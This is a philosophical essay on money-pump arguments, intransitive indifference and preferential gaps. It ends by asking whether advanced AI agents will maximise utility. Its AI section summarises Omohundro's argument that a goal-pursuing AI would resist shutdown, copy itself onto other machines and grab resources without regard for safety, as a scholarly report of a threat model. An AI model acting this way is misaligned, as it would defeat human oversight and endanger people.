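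By all of these criteria, the drinker's preferences have gaps, but the criteria all assume that options are indifferent only if one can replace the other without affecting any further comparison or leading to a loss. If x can replace y in this way, and y can replace z, then x can replace z, so indifference is transitive by definition. Luce's claim that a person can be intransitively indifferent is then false whatever people choose. So we can't use the criteria to test whether he was right about indifference in his own sense, which requires only that the person notice no difference. The criteria are also consistent with the fact that a single choice function fits both readings, since an observer who uses them has already decided that weak preference is transitive.

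Other methods assume that preferences are complete, so they can't detect gaps. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage suggested a way to find out whether someone who picks a over b strictly prefers a. If they are indifferent, adding any bonus to b, however small, should make them pick b. If they strictly prefer a, a small enough bonus should make no difference. Danan (2006) turns this suggestion into a theorem in *Revealed preference and indifferent selection*, without assuming transitivity. He does assume that whenever an agent weakly prefers one option to another, arbitrarily small changes to the first can make it strictly better, which he describes as having thin indifference curves.

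The threshold drinker's indifference curves are thick. If the drinker habitually takes a over b, they need not switch until the bonus on b exceeds 1.6, so an observer using Savage's test would conclude that they strictly prefer a. If the drinker habitually takes b, they need not switch until the bonus on a exceeds 0.4, and the observer would conclude that they strictly prefer b. In both cases the observer would mistake a habit for a strict preference.

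Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, avoids this mistake by letting people select several options at once. He offered 138 laboratory subjects 50 menus of gift-card pairs. At the end, one menu was drawn at random and each subject received an item from it, chosen at random if they had selected everything on that menu. An indifferent person therefore lost nothing by selecting everything, while someone with a favourite risked getting something worse. He then found the smallest number of choices that must be discarded for the rest to fit a complete and transitive ranking that allows ties.

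The coffee drinker would select every permissible cup from each of the three pairs and from the full menu. A ranking with a and b tied above c fits all of these choices except the one from {b, c}, so Gerasimou would discard that choice and describe the drinker as indifferent between a and b, with one mistake. For each of 100 of his subjects, he had to discard at most 15 of 50 choices, and for 83 per cent of those 100 the best-fitting ranking had at least one tie. Some of these ties may be gaps in the preferences, because Gerasimou fitted only complete rankings, in which any gap has to appear as a tie, a strict preference or a mistake. The ties therefore don't necessarily contradict Mandler's claim that indifference is rare.

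Indifference and a gap may be easier to tell apart when people can put off a choice. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022) describes a model in which an agent chooses when one option on the menu is most preferred and otherwise defers. A coffee drinker with gaps who followed this model would take a from {a, c} but defer on the other menus. An indifferent drinker would have no reason to defer. However, people may also defer because they want another sip before deciding, so deferral is evidence of a gap only if we can rule out a wish for more information.

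### Which arguments depend on the label

The conclusion of the coherence argument doesn't depend on whether we call the drinker's intransitive indifference a form of indifference or a gap in the preferences. Maximising expected utility requires both completeness and transitivity, so the drinker isn't an expected-utility maximiser in either case.

The label does affect which axiom the drinker's defenders have to dispute. Gustafsson's argument for transitivity assumes completeness, which he defends separately. If the drinker has gaps, that argument doesn't apply, and the drinker is a counterexample to completeness instead. Gustafsson also anticipates the opposite move, which is to call a gap indifference. Suppose someone is indifferent between free trips to Austin and Boston, and would still be indifferent if the Boston trip cost a dollar. Gustafsson replies that this indifference is as insensitive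 to sourings as a gap is, and that a version of his money pump for gaps would work against it.

On his reply, whether an agent can be exploited depends on whether its lack of preference persists when one option is soured, whether we call that lack indifference or a gap. The threshold drinker's does persist. This also helps the drinker's defenders, because any defence against the money pump for gaps also works against the version for threshold indifference. For example, a policy that protects agents with gaps by referring only to their strict preferences would also protect the drinker.

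The case for β does depend on whether we call intransitive indifference a form of indifference or a gap. The best argument for β assumes that two options are both permissible in the same choice only if they are equally good, and an agent with gaps in its preferences has no reason to accept this. A defender of β would first have to show that the agent should have complete preferences.

Calling the drinker's indifference a gap does not repair the conflict with independence, since the threshold drinker still has no strict preference between a coin toss for a or tea and one for c or tea. However, an agent with gaps can have the same preferences over the cups and satisfy independence. Suppose it has two utility functions:

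| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| First function | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Second function | 1 | 2 | 0 |

This agent strictly prefers one lottery to another when both functions give it a higher expected utility, is indifferent when both give the two lotteries equal expected utility, and otherwise has a gap. It strictly prefers a to c and has gaps between b and the other cups, so it chooses among the cups as the drinker does. But it strictly prefers the coin toss for a or tea to the one for c or tea, because both functions give the first a higher expected utility. Its preferences satisfy transitivity, independence and continuity, and violate only completeness. Choices between lotteries can therefore distinguish two agents that choose identically among the cups.

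### Ignorance of a precise ranking

Some threshold cases may reflect the agent's limited knowledge of what it values, rather than indifference or a gap in those values. Perhaps the drinker enjoys b more than c but can't detect it. The utilities of 1.2, 0.6 and 0 would then measure real enjoyment, and the threshold would describe the drinker's knowledge of it. This would explain why the drinker has a hidden ranking at all. *Why Is Choice Stochastic?* (Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues, 2025) gives the idea some support, since it attributes inconsistent choices mainly to weak underlying preferences rather than to deliberate randomising.

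If this is right, the indirect comparisons used to defend β are evidence about enjoyment, and the drinker should stop treating the cups as tied. Even an agent with no such evidence can have a reason to choose consistently. In *Preferences under Ignorance*, Gossner and Kuzmics study an agent that knows nothing about the payoffs of its alternatives until it has made a large number of choices. If it has an outside option once it learns the payoffs, it does best to choose as if it had strict preferences over all the alternatives. This result supports transitive choices, but any strict ranking will do, so it doesn't show that the agent already had a ranking to discover.

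Chang's example of coffee and tea is much harder to explain by ignorance. The taster knows how both drinks taste, and another sip may not help, because the difficulty is in weighing pungency against fragrance. We can test whether the drinker's ties result from ignorance by checking whether a more sensitive palate or more comparisons reduce them. If a tie remains when there is nothing more to learn about either option, ignorance is a poor explanation.

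Charges also weaken the evidence from indirect comparisons. Among the free cups, a ranks above b because only a beats c. If we add b⁻, which is cup b with a charge worth 0.1, the drinker strictly prefers b to b⁻ but has no strict preference between a and b⁻, whose values are 1.2 and 0.5. The comparison with c therefore favours a while the comparison with b⁻ favours b, so the hidden ranking no longer places a above b. The preferences over the charged and uncharged cups also fail to form an interval order, because the drinker has a strict preference within each of the pairs {a, a⁻} and {b, b⁻} but none between a cup in one pair and a cup in the other. Someone who thinks the drinker is ignorant can set b⁻ aside and compare a and b only through other cups, on the grounds that the drinker is trying to judge sweetness. But that is a claim about what the drinker values, and the preferences alone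 don't establish it.

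## Can an agent with intransitive indifference be exploited?

The coherence argument applies to the coffee drinker only if their intransitive preferences cause them to lose something. Most money pumps target cycles of strict preference, and the best of these pumps sets a standard for judging attempts to exploit the drinker.

### Exploiting a strict cycle

The sugar-saving drinker from the first section prefers b to a, c to b and a to c. In the standard pump, this drinker starts with a, swaps it for b, swaps b for c, and then pays a small charge to get a back. The drinker ends up with a⁻, which is cup a with that charge.

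A drinker who knows about all three offers in advance can avoid being exploited by using backward induction, which means predicting later choices and taking them into account in earlier ones. At the last offer the drinker would give up c for a⁻, so accepting the second offer leads to a⁻, which the drinker likes less than b. The drinker therefore makes the first swap, refuses the second and pays nothing.

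Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, prevent this escape by putting the payment first. In their Upfront Money Pump, the drinker holds a and knows that three offers are coming, each of which ends the series if accepted:

1. Pay the small charge and keep a.
2. Swap a for c.
3. Swap a for b.

At the third offer the drinker would take b, which they prefer to a. The second offer is therefore a choice between c and b, and the drinker would take c. That makes the first offer a choice between a⁻ and c, so the drinker pays and gets a⁻. If they had refused all three offers, they would have kept a and paid nothing.

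Rabinowicz had earlier designed a pump in which the exploiter repeats any offer that the agent refuses. Backward induction gives the same result, but only if the agent trusts itself to choose rationally even after it has chosen irrationally. The Upfront Money Pump needs only the weaker assumption that the agent is rational, and expects to be rational, at points it can reach without an irrational choice. This is enough because every move that backward induction selects ends the series. Suppose that it were rational to refuse the first offer. If it were also rational to refuse the second, the drinker would expect to take b at the third, so it would prefer to accept c at the second. Refusing the second offer is therefore irrational, and the drinker would take c. But the drinker prefers a⁻ to c, so refusing the first offer was irrational too.

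If the agent keeps each preference in the cycle despite a one-cent difference, a longer series of the same kind can cost it more than a million dollars. In a related problem from Rabinowicz's *A centipede for intransitive preferrers* (2001), an agent with cyclic preferences passes up a sure benefit because it looks ahead.

Dougherty's *A Deluxe Money Pump* (2014) presents a money pump that doesn't rely on backward induction. Its agent, Jones, owns a pint each of vanilla, strawberry and chocolate ice cream and has cyclic preferences over the flavours. She can swap vanilla and some money for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate, and chocolate for vanilla. Each swap leaves her with a pint she prefers, whether or not she makes the other two, so she accepts all three and ends up with the same three pints and less money. The argument assumes that her preference between two flavours doesn't depend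 on what else she owns, and that accepting one swap doesn't cause her to accept another.

Gustafsson lists the premises of his own argument against cycles, which uses the Upfront Money Pump:

- Backward induction: an agent takes its predicted later choices into account, at least at points it can reach without an irrational choice.
- Unexploitability: it is irrational to pay knowingly for something one strictly prefers to have for free, and could have kept for free by refusing every offer.
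- Continuity of preference: if an agent strictly prefers x to y, there is a charge that makes x strictly worse but still strictly better than y.
- Separability: what it is rational to choose at some point depends only on what the agent can still reach from there.
- Possibility: the offers could occur in the required order.
- Invulnerability: if some possible situation would force an agent with certain preferences to violate a requirement of rationality, those preferences are irrational in every situation.

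Because of the last premise, it doesn't matter how rare exploiters are. The argument is about what cyclic preferences would force an agent to do. Gustafsson doesn't claim that people who have them are likely to lose money.

### Why the same offers fail against the coffee drinker

The coffee drinker, who prefers a to c but is indifferent between b and each of the other cups, pays nothing when given the three offers. At the third offer, the drinker may keep a or swap it for b, so refusing the second offer leads to a or b. Neither is worse than c, and a is better, so the drinker refuses the second offer. The first offer is then a choice between a⁻ and whichever of a or b the drinker ends up with. The drinker prefers a to a⁻ and doesn't prefer a⁻ to b, so they refuse that offer too.

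Gustafsson considers this case and concludes that the pump fails. To predict choices between two permissible options, he uses a rule he calls precautionary backward induction. The rule excludes a move if one of its possible results is less preferred than one of the alternative's, and none of the alternative's possible results is less preferred than any of the move's.

Another argument against cyclic preferences doesn't involve a series of trades. Whichever cup the sugar-saving drinker takes from the full menu, they prefer another, so no choice is stable. Levy objects in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic* that this assumes an agent's preferences over pairs carry over to the menu of three. Even with that assumption, the argument doesn't apply to the coffee drinker, who has two stable choices, a and b.

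### A loop of permitted trades

An exploiter can still lead the coffee drinker round a loop. As before, cups a, b and c are worth 1.2, 0.6 and 0, the threshold is 1, and charges are on the same scale. The drinker starts with a and makes three trades:

1. They swap a for b, which is 0.6 worse.
2. They swap b for c, which is another 0.6 worse.
3. They pay 0.19 to swap c for a. With that charge a is worth 1.01, which exceeds the value of c by more than the threshold.

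The drinker has cup a again and has lost 0.19. The payment lowers the value of every cup equally, so later comparisons don't change and the loop can repeat.

Gustafsson calls a money pump forcing if rationality requires the agent to go along with every step. The loop is merely permitting, since the drinker may refuse either of the first two swaps and has to accept only the third. Gustafsson considers pumps that aren't forcing implausible as exploitation schemes, because the victim may stop partway. If the drinker keeps b, the exploiter has given up b for a and received no money.

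*Money pumping*, a post on an online forum, doesn't require a money pump to be forcing. It also counts trades about which the agent is indifferent, on the grounds that the agent will accept them. The coffee loop is a money pump by that definition, but an indifferent agent may refuse a trade. A drinker who always keeps the sweeter of two cups that taste alike never completes the loop. One who tosses a coin when the cups taste alike will complete it if the exploiter keeps offering. Each of the first two swaps then takes two offers on average, and the drinker accepts the third at once, so a loop takes five offers on average.

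Whether one loop leaves the drinker worse off by their own standards depends on whether they notice small amounts of money. A drinker who is exact about money strictly prefers a free cup to the same cup at any charge, so they would rather have kept the original cup than have gone round even once. A drinker who is vague about money applies the threshold of 1 to charges as well as taste. Losing 0.19 in one loop, or even 0.95 in five, is too little to make this drinker prefer the starting position. After six loops the loss is 1.14, and the vague drinker strictly prefers the cup they started with, even though they never traded for something they liked less than what they gave up.

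The unexploitability principle applies only when the agent strictly prefers getting something for free to paying for it. If the drinkers know about the offers in advance, the exact drinker violates this principle after one loop and the vague drinker after six. But neither drinker's preferences force the violation, so the invulnerability principle doesn't imply that those preferences are irrational.

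### Turning indifference into a strict cycle

Money pumps against strict cycles can be forcing, so several philosophers have tried to show that an agent with intransitive indifference must also have a strict cycle. The simplest attempt uses small charges. Gustafsson assumes that if an agent is indifferent between x and y, any charge that makes y worse than before also makes it worse than x. Together with continuity of preference, this assumption implies that anyone with the coffee drinker's preferences has a strict cycle over priced cups, like the drinker in the last section who always preferred the cheaper of two cups that taste alike.

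The assumption doesn't hold for the threshold drinker, because a small charge on a doesn't make them prefer b. Other charges can't produce a cycle either. Whether the drinker is exact or vague about money, they strictly prefer one priced cup to another only if its value minus the charge is higher, and a cycle would require some cup to have a higher net value than itself.

In 1987 the philosopher George Schumm tried to produce a cycle by combining three dimensions. Mongin describes his agent as ranking nine objects, with the coffee drinker's pattern of preferences in each dimension. The method works with trays that hold a coffee, a tea and a cocoa, each containing one, two or three lumps of sugar:

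| | Coffee | Tea | Cocoa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tray 1 | 3 lumps | 2 lumps | 1 lump |
| Tray 2 | 2 lumps | 1 lump | 3 lumps |
| Tray 3 | 1 lump | 3 lumps | 2 lumps |

Suppose the drinker can't taste a difference of one lump in any drink, but can taste a difference of two and prefers the sweeter drink. The cocoa tastes better on tray 2 than on tray 1, and the tea and coffee taste the same on both trays, so the drinker prefers tray 2 to tray 1. The drinker also prefers tray 3 to tray 2 because of the tea, and tray 1 to tray 3 because of the coffee. Schumm concluded that anyone who gives up the transitivity of indifference can't plausibly keep the transitivity of strict preference.

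Sven Ove Hansson objected in 1993 that the argument covers only agents with the same intransitive pattern in three separate dimensions, and Gustafsson later agreed. If the drinker could taste every lump in the tea, tray 1 would be better than tray 2 in one respect and worse in another, so the drinker would not straightforwardly prefer tray 2. And someone who cares only about the taste of a single cup of coffee isn't choosing between trays.

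### Three lotteries

In 2010 Gustafsson replaced Schumm's dimensions with uncertain events, so that the intransitive pattern needs to occur only once. Suppose a roulette wheel stops on red, blue or green, and three lotteries award the cups as follows:

| | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | a | b | c |
| Lottery 2 | b | c | a |
| Lottery 3 | c | a | b |

His premise is a dominance principle. An agent should strictly prefer one lottery to another if its outcome is at least as preferred in every event and strictly preferred in some event with a positive probability. Applied to the coffee drinker, it gives three strict preferences:

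- Lottery 2 over lottery 1: on green the drinker gets a instead of c, and on red and blue the two cups taste alike.
- Lottery 3 over lottery 2: on blue the drinker gets a instead of c, and on red and green the two cups taste alike.
- Lottery 1 over lottery 3: on red the drinker gets a instead of c, and on blue and green the two cups taste alike.

The drinker now has a cycle of strict preferences, so the Upfront Money Pump applies. A drinker who holds lottery 1 gets three offers: pay a small charge to keep it, swap it for lottery 3, or swap it for lottery 2. The drinker pays the charge, by the same reasoning as before.

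Mongin objects to how Gustafsson applies the dominance principle, not to the principle itself. He does note that only a weaker version, in which one lottery must be strictly better in every event, has universal support. The probabilities are the agent's own, and the agent may think one of the events impossible whatever the exploiter says about the wheel. A drinker who is sure that red won't come up no longer prefers lottery 1 to lottery 3, and Mongin says that the remaining preferences form a well-behaved ordering.

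That seems too generous. Lotteries 1 and 3 give cups that taste alike on both blue and green, so a drinker who ignores red should be indifferent between them. Yet the drinker prefers lottery 3 to lottery 2 and lottery 2 to lottery 1. The drinker's strict preferences are then intransitive, which is a more serious failing than intransitive indifference.

Mongin's deeper objection is that preferences may depend on the event. He imagines a rock climber choosing among Mont Blanc (4,810 metres), Monte Rosa (4,633 metres) and Gran Paradiso (4,061 metres) for a climb in a year's time, without knowing how fit they will be. All three climbs will be equally dull if the climber is in excellent shape, and equally horrible if they are in poor shape. The climber will have the coffee drinker's pattern only if their fitness is fair, preferring the highest mountain to the lowest but being indifferent between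 the middle one and either of the others.

With those three levels of fitness as the events, the lotteries don't form a strict cycle, because only one of the events produces a strict preference, for lottery 2 over lottery 1. Mongin shows that the construction needs at least three strict preferences in total across the events. An event with the coffee drinker's pattern can supply only one of them, so the construction needs three such events.

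Mongin thinks that using a roulette wheel instead of fitness doesn't help, because the climber is still uncertain about their fitness. There are then nine combinations of colour and fitness, and the climber's preferences differ across the three fitness levels within each colour. However, if the wheel is independent of fitness, each colour leaves the climber as uncertain as before, and it is hard to see why their overall preferences between the mountains should change. Gustafsson's 2022 version of the dominance principle allows for this, since the outcome in an event may itself be uncertain. In any case, Mongin claims only that the argument has a restricted scope. It still applies to someone whose taste in coffee has nothing to do with the colour on a roulette wheel.

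### Dominance and expected utility

The threshold drinker has a more direct reason to reject the dominance principle. If red, blue and green are equally likely, each lottery has an expected utility of (1.2 + 0.6 + 0)/3 = 0.6, so a drinker who applies the threshold to expected utility is indifferent between all three. Swapping lottery 1 for lottery 2 gives the drinker a one-third chance of gaining 1.2 and a two-thirds chance of losing 0.6. The dominance principle counts the gain, because it exceeds the threshold, but ignores the two possible losses that together cancel it out.

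If the events aren't equally likely, the drinker may strictly prefer one lottery to another. But each strict preference is for a lottery with a higher expected utility, so these preferences can't form a cycle. Nobody invented this type of agent just to escape the pump. Fishburn's survey *Intransitive Indifference in Preference Theory* covers expected utility, among other areas.

This defence assumes that the utilities measure something the drinker cares about even when they can't taste it. A drinker who cares only about noticeable differences has a good reason to accept the dominance principle, because the cup from lottery 2 will taste no worse than the one from lottery 1 whatever colour comes up, and will taste better on green. So if there is an underlying quantity, the drinker can reject the lottery cycle but has to answer the argument for β from indirect comparisons. That argument fails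 without such a quantity, but the lottery cycle is then harder to avoid.

### The premises for full transitivity

In his book, Gustafsson defends full transitivity with both the small-charge argument and the lottery argument. Each adds two premises to the six in the argument against cycles. Both add completeness. The small-charge argument also adds the principle about charges, which he calls Unidimensional IP-Transitivity, and the lottery argument adds the dominance principle.

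The coffee drinker's preferences are complete by stipulation, but this part of the argument doesn't require completeness. Gustafsson shows that both routes also work without it, against any chain of weak preferences that a strict preference closes into a loop. The drinker has such a chain because they weakly prefer b to a and c to b, but strictly prefer a to c.

He concedes that the principle about charges partly assumes what he is trying to prove, because it is a special case of transitivity. Someone who is indifferent between a trip to Austin and a trip to Boston, with or without a dollar's charge, is a counterexample to both the principle and transitivity. He therefore also offers the lottery argument.

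A drinker who is vague about money also violates continuity of preference, one of the original six premises. This drinker strictly prefers a to c, but no charge can make a strictly worse than before and still leave it strictly preferred to c. The charge would have to exceed 1 to make a strictly worse, and any charge of 0.2 or more removes the strict preference for a over c.

Gustafsson anticipates something like this for people who care only about noticeable differences, and suggests replacing the certain charge with a chance of one. The vague drinker satisfies that version. A gamble with a nine-in-ten chance of getting cup a free and a one-in-ten chance of paying 1.1 for it is worth 1.09, enough to be strictly better than c. But a cycle would also require b to be strictly better than this gamble, and b is worth only 0.6. The probabilistic version therefore still depends on the principle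 about charges, which both drinkers reject.

Gustafsson can defend the transitivity of strict preference while assuming less. Consider an agent with a P b, b P c and a I c. Let c⁺ be c with a bonus small enough that the agent still prefers b to c⁺. The agent holds a and gets four offers in order: pay to keep a, swap it for b, swap it for c⁺, or swap it for c. At the last offer, the agent may permissibly keep a or take c. It would therefore take c⁺ at the third offer, since c⁺ is better than c and no worse than a. It would take b at the second, because it prefers b to c⁺, so at the first it pays to keep a rather than end up with b.

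Besides completeness and the premises behind precautionary backward induction, this argument needs only two modest assumptions about small changes. The first is that some bonus is small enough to leave b better than c⁺. The second is that if an agent is indifferent between two options, adding a bonus to one doesn't make it worse than the other. The coffee drinker can accept both. But as Gustafsson notes, the method doesn't work on the drinker's own preferences. The bonus would have to be added to b, and the method would work only if the drinker preferred c to the improved b, which they don't. His case against intransitive indifference therefore rests on stronger premises than his case against intransitive strict preference.

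### The Precaution Money Pump

Gustafsson calls his money pump for preferential gaps the Precaution Money Pump. As noted earlier, he thinks a version of it would also work against indifference like that between Austin and Boston. Let a⁻⁻ be cup a with a larger charge than a⁻, and b⁻ be cup b with a charge. The agent holds a and knows about four offers, each of which ends the series if accepted:

1. Pay the smaller charge and keep a (a⁻).
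2. Pay the larger charge and keep a (a⁻⁻).
3. Swap a for b.
4. Swap a for b and pay a charge (b⁻).

The agent must strictly prefer a to a⁻, a⁻ to a⁻⁻, and b to b⁻, and have no strict preference between any version of a and any version of b. At the fourth offer, it might keep a or take b⁻. It would therefore accept b at the third offer, because refusing could lead to b⁻, which is worse, and couldn't lead to anything it prefers to b. At the second offer, it might choose either a⁻⁻ or b. It therefore accepts a⁻ at the first offer, because refusing could lead to a⁻⁻, which is worse, and couldn't lead to anything it prefers to a⁻. An agent that uses precautionary backward induction must therefore pay for a cup it could have kept for free.

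Gustafsson doesn't test this pump against a semiorder, so the next few paragraphs give a new, unpublished derivation from his decision tree. If an agent's preferences over all five priced cups form a semiorder, they can't be the preferences that the pump requires, because those violate two of Scott and Suppes's axioms. The third axiom, applied to the chain from a to a⁻ to a⁻⁻, implies that the agent strictly prefers a to b or b to a⁻⁻. The second axiom, applied to the preferences for a over a⁻ and for b over b⁻, implies that the agent strictly prefers a to b⁻ or b to a⁻. The pump requires that the agent have none of these four preferences.

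The vague drinker is such an agent, who notices a charge only if it is greater than 1. Let the two charges on a be 1.01 and 2.02 and the charge on b be 1.01. Then a⁻ is worth 0.19, a⁻⁻ is worth −0.82 and b⁻ is worth −0.41. At the fourth offer the drinker would keep a, which is 1.61 better than b⁻. At the third they may take b or keep a. They would refuse the second, because both a and b are more than 1 better than a⁻⁻. They would also refuse the first, because a is 1.01 better than a⁻ and b isn't worse than a⁻. The drinker ends up with a or b and pays nothing.

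More generally, an agent can limit its losses in any finite series of offers it knows in advance if a single utility function with a threshold of 1 represents its preferences over everything it could end up with. If it follows precautionary backward induction, the utility of its final outcome is never more than 1 below that of the best outcome it could have reached.

At a final choice, this is the cut-off rule for threshold agents. For an earlier choice, assume that it holds for all later ones, so that each option's possible results lie within 1 of that option's best. Let M be the highest possible result of any option, and let A be an option that could lead to M. Nothing can exclude A, because none of its possible results is more than 1 below M. Now suppose another option, B, could lead to something more than 1 below M. Then all of B's possible results are below M, so none of A's is more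 than 1 worse than any of B's. Precaution therefore excludes B. All the remaining results are within 1 of M, and the same argument applies to each earlier choice, back to the first.

So if this agent knows the offers in advance, no money pump can leave it with something it strictly disprefers to what it could have had. The same proof covers chance events between the choices if the threshold applies to expected utility, because if every result falls at most 1 short of the best, the average shortfall is also at most 1. Suppose the vague drinker in the coffee loop knows about all six rounds and can end the series by refusing a swap. The drinker then completes at most two rounds, because at the start of the third, going on could lead to b after five payments, which is 1.17 worse than stopping. Without foresight, the same drinker can lose 1.14, as we saw.

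### When money is easier to notice than taste

The result depends on the threshold applying to money as well as taste. Most people can tell £2.00 from £2.10 more easily than two lumps of sugar from three, and a drinker who is exact about money can be exploited. Suppose a comes with a charge of 0, 0.1 or 0.2, and b with a charge of 0 or 0.1. The three versions of a are then worth 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0, and the two versions of b are worth 0.6 and 0.5. The drinker strictly prefers the cheaper of any two identical cups, but is indifferent between any version of a and any version of b, because their values differ by at most 0.7, which is within the threshold. These are the preferences that the Precaution Money Pump requires, so the drinker pays 0.1 to keep a.

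As we saw in the last section, this drinker's preferences no longer form a semiorder once we add priced cups. So whether the money pump works depends on preferences that the original example doesn't specify.

The payment can be much larger. Suppose the charge is 1.5 at the first offer and 1.55 at the second. Cup a at the higher charge is worth −0.35, which is 0.95 below b, so the drinker still has no strict preference between them. Precautionary backward induction requires the drinker to pay 1.5 for a cup worth only 1.2 to them, to rule out paying 1.55 later. But they could avoid paying 1.55 anyway by refusing the second offer and taking b for free. The problem seems to lie at least as much in the rule as in the preferences.

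Gustafsson defends the rule with a simpler case. Suppose the drinker can keep a, or give it up for a later choice between a⁻ and b. Giving up a and then taking a⁻ means paying for something that was free, so that pair of choices is irrational. Gustafsson assumes that an irrational series of choices must include an irrational choice, unless the agent's beliefs or preferences are themselves irrational. The second choice isn't irrational, because only a⁻ and b are available and the drinker prefers neither, so the first choice must be irrational. He also assumes that the rationality of a choice can't depend on what the agent goes on to do, so giving up a is irrational even if the drinker would go on to take b.

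Gustafsson reports a possible counterexample from Rabinowicz to the assumption about series. Suppose an agent is undecided between two rankings. One puts b first, then a, then a⁻, and the other puts a first, then a⁻, then b. Swapping a for b makes sense on the first ranking, and swapping b for a⁻ makes sense on the second, but together the swaps replace a with a⁻, which is worse on both. Gustafsson replies that if a series is forbidden but none of its steps is, the prohibition never guides the agent away from completing the series.

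Another objection is that an agent may already know how it will choose between options when it prefers neither. A drinker who is certain to take the free cup b at the second offer runs no risk of paying 1.55, so they seem to have no reason to pay 1.5 at the first. Gustafsson answers that his argument assumes nothing about what the agent expects to do. In his view, the objection would succeed only if it were irrational for the drinker to depart from their usual way of breaking ties once they reach the second offer. That would contradict separability, because the drinker would then be choosing only between a⁻⁻ and b, and they prefer neither.

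## What follows for the claim that advanced AI agents will maximise utility?

Money-pump arguments can be taken to support both the claim that rationality requires transitive preferences and the claim that advanced AI agents will have them. Gustafsson argues only for the first claim.

Neither conclusion implies the other. An AI agent might keep an irrational preference because nobody ever exploits it, or its training might give it transitive preferences even though rationality permits others. The coherence argument needs the second conclusion, so its defenders have to explain what would remove intransitive preferences from a real system.

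### From Omohundro to Thornley

In a talk that Self-Aware Systems (2007) published, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that an AI that can improve itself will try to eliminate its irrationalities and vulnerabilities, meaning places where it is subject to loss or possible death. He concluded that all such systems should converge on a small class of rational economic agents, whether they start out as neural networks, evolutionary algorithms or theorem provers. In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, Omohundro (2007) linked this class to John von Neumann's work on microeconomics.

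Omohundro (2008) argued that even a chess-playing robot would be dangerous without special precautions. It would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. Nobody would have to program this behaviour, because it would follow from pursuing a goal.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made the argument widely known among people who work on AI safety. His *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), written for Arbital, asks why an AI would care about a formalism that happens to be popular with academics. He answers that an agent without consistent utilities will sometimes choose a dominated strategy. His opening example is a money pump against cyclic preferences over pizza toppings.

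In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley traces the claim back to Omohundro's 2007 paper and finds two errors there. The first is that Omohundro ignores completeness and so mistakes acyclicity for transitivity. The two are equivalent for an agent that has a strict preference between every two options. If such an agent has x P y and y P z, then z P x would create a cycle, so it must have x P z. But when an agent lacks some of these strict preferences, as the coffee drinker does, its preferences can be acyclic without being transitive.

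The second error is that Omohundro ignores continuity. He presents his argument about choice under risk as a simpler version of the one in a 1987 paper by Green. But Green assumes continuity and every other von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom except independence, and claims only qualified support for independence.

Thornley also goes through the other results that people have called coherence theorems:

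- Savage's theorem and the Bolker–Jeffrey theorem resemble von Neumann and Morgenstern's. They connect axioms with a representation and don't mention dominated strategies.
- Dutch book arguments do concern guaranteed losses. They show that an agent will accept a losing set of bets if its degrees of belief violate the rules of probability, but they place no limits on its preferences. Cox's theorem is also only about beliefs.
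- The Complete Class Theorem concerns policies for choosing actions in response to observations. It states that such a policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some probability distribution that gives every possible circumstance a positive probability. However, it assumes from the start that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

So none of these theorems implies that the coffee drinker will choose a dominated strategy. Some readers objected that the title is an overstatement, because the theorems are real and plainly concern coherence. This dispute is mostly about wording. The coherence argument still depends on money pumps, and one can reject their premises.

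### A policy of remembering refused options

Thornley rejects the assumption that an agent with preferential gaps might choose any option it has no strict preference against. The agent could instead follow a policy of never choosing an option if it has already turned down one that it strictly prefers.

This policy stops the coffee loop at the second trade. The drinker may swap a for b, but then refuses to swap b for c, because they have already given up a and strictly prefer a to c. They therefore never pay the 0.19 that would complete the loop.

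The policy also limits a more direct scheme. Suppose an exploiter repeatedly asks the vague drinker, who notices only charges above the threshold of 1, to pay 0.19 for the cup they already have. A drinker who compares each new position only with the last one may go on paying forever. Under the policy, they also compare it with the free cup they first gave up. After five trades they have paid 0.95, which is within the threshold, but they refuse a sixth because it would bring the total to 1.14.

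The exact drinker, who notices every charge, would refuse the first of these trades. They were vulnerable to the Precaution Money Pump, which has four offers: pay 0.1 to keep a, pay 0.2 to keep a, swap a for b, or swap a for b and pay 0.1. A drinker who has refused to pay 0.1 at the first offer won't pay 0.2 at the second. By the last offer, they have turned down b for free, so they won't take it at a charge. Refusing the first offer can therefore lead only to a or b without a charge, so the drinker has no reason to pay and the pump fails.

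Thornley proves that the policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance what trades are coming, and it can use backward induction. Suppose the agent can either take X or move on to a choice between Y and Z. If it moves on, at least one of Y and Z isn't strictly worse than X, since otherwise it would have taken X. Suppose also that the policy excludes Y and leaves only Z, although the agent strictly prefers Y to Z. The policy excludes Y only if the agent strictly prefers X to Y. By transitivity, the agent then also strictly prefers X to Z, so both Y and Z are strictly worse than X, which is a contradiction. Thornley says that the proof easily extends to longer series of choices.

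Every semiorder meets the assumption that strict preference is transitive, but an agent with a P b, b P c and a I c violates it. If this agent gave up a for a choice between b and c, the policy would exclude b and leave the agent with c, although it prefers b to c.

If the agent can always refuse a trade and keep what it has, it doesn't even need foresight. Suppose it holds h, and strictly prefers nothing it has turned down to h. If someone offers it an option it strictly prefers to h, it can accept, because anything it strictly prefers to the new option it also strictly prefers to h. It can refuse any other offer and keep h. In both cases, it still strictly prefers nothing it has turned down to what it now holds, so memory and transitive strict preferences are enough. Foresight matters when the agent can't keep what it has, for example if it gives up a for a later choice and then finds that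 only c is left.

However, the policy doesn't prevent every dominated strategy. The vague drinker paid 0.95 for a cup they could have kept for free. Since the drinker cares about money, making the five payments was a dominated strategy, but the policy allowed it because the drinker has no strict preference against it. The policy therefore fully protects only agents, like the exact drinker, that strictly prefer getting any option for free to paying for it.

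### Resolute choice

An obvious objection to the policy is that past options shouldn't matter. Once the drinker has b, cup a is gone whether they choose b or c. Under Gustafsson's separability principle, the lost opportunity to keep a should not affect that choice.

Gustafsson develops this into a case against resolute choice, which means following a plan because one has adopted it, even if one would otherwise choose differently. The sugar-saving drinker, whose preferences are cyclic, could escape the Upfront Money Pump by planning to refuse all three offers, but at the last one they would prefer to swap a for b. Gustafsson considers several ways in which they might stick to the plan:

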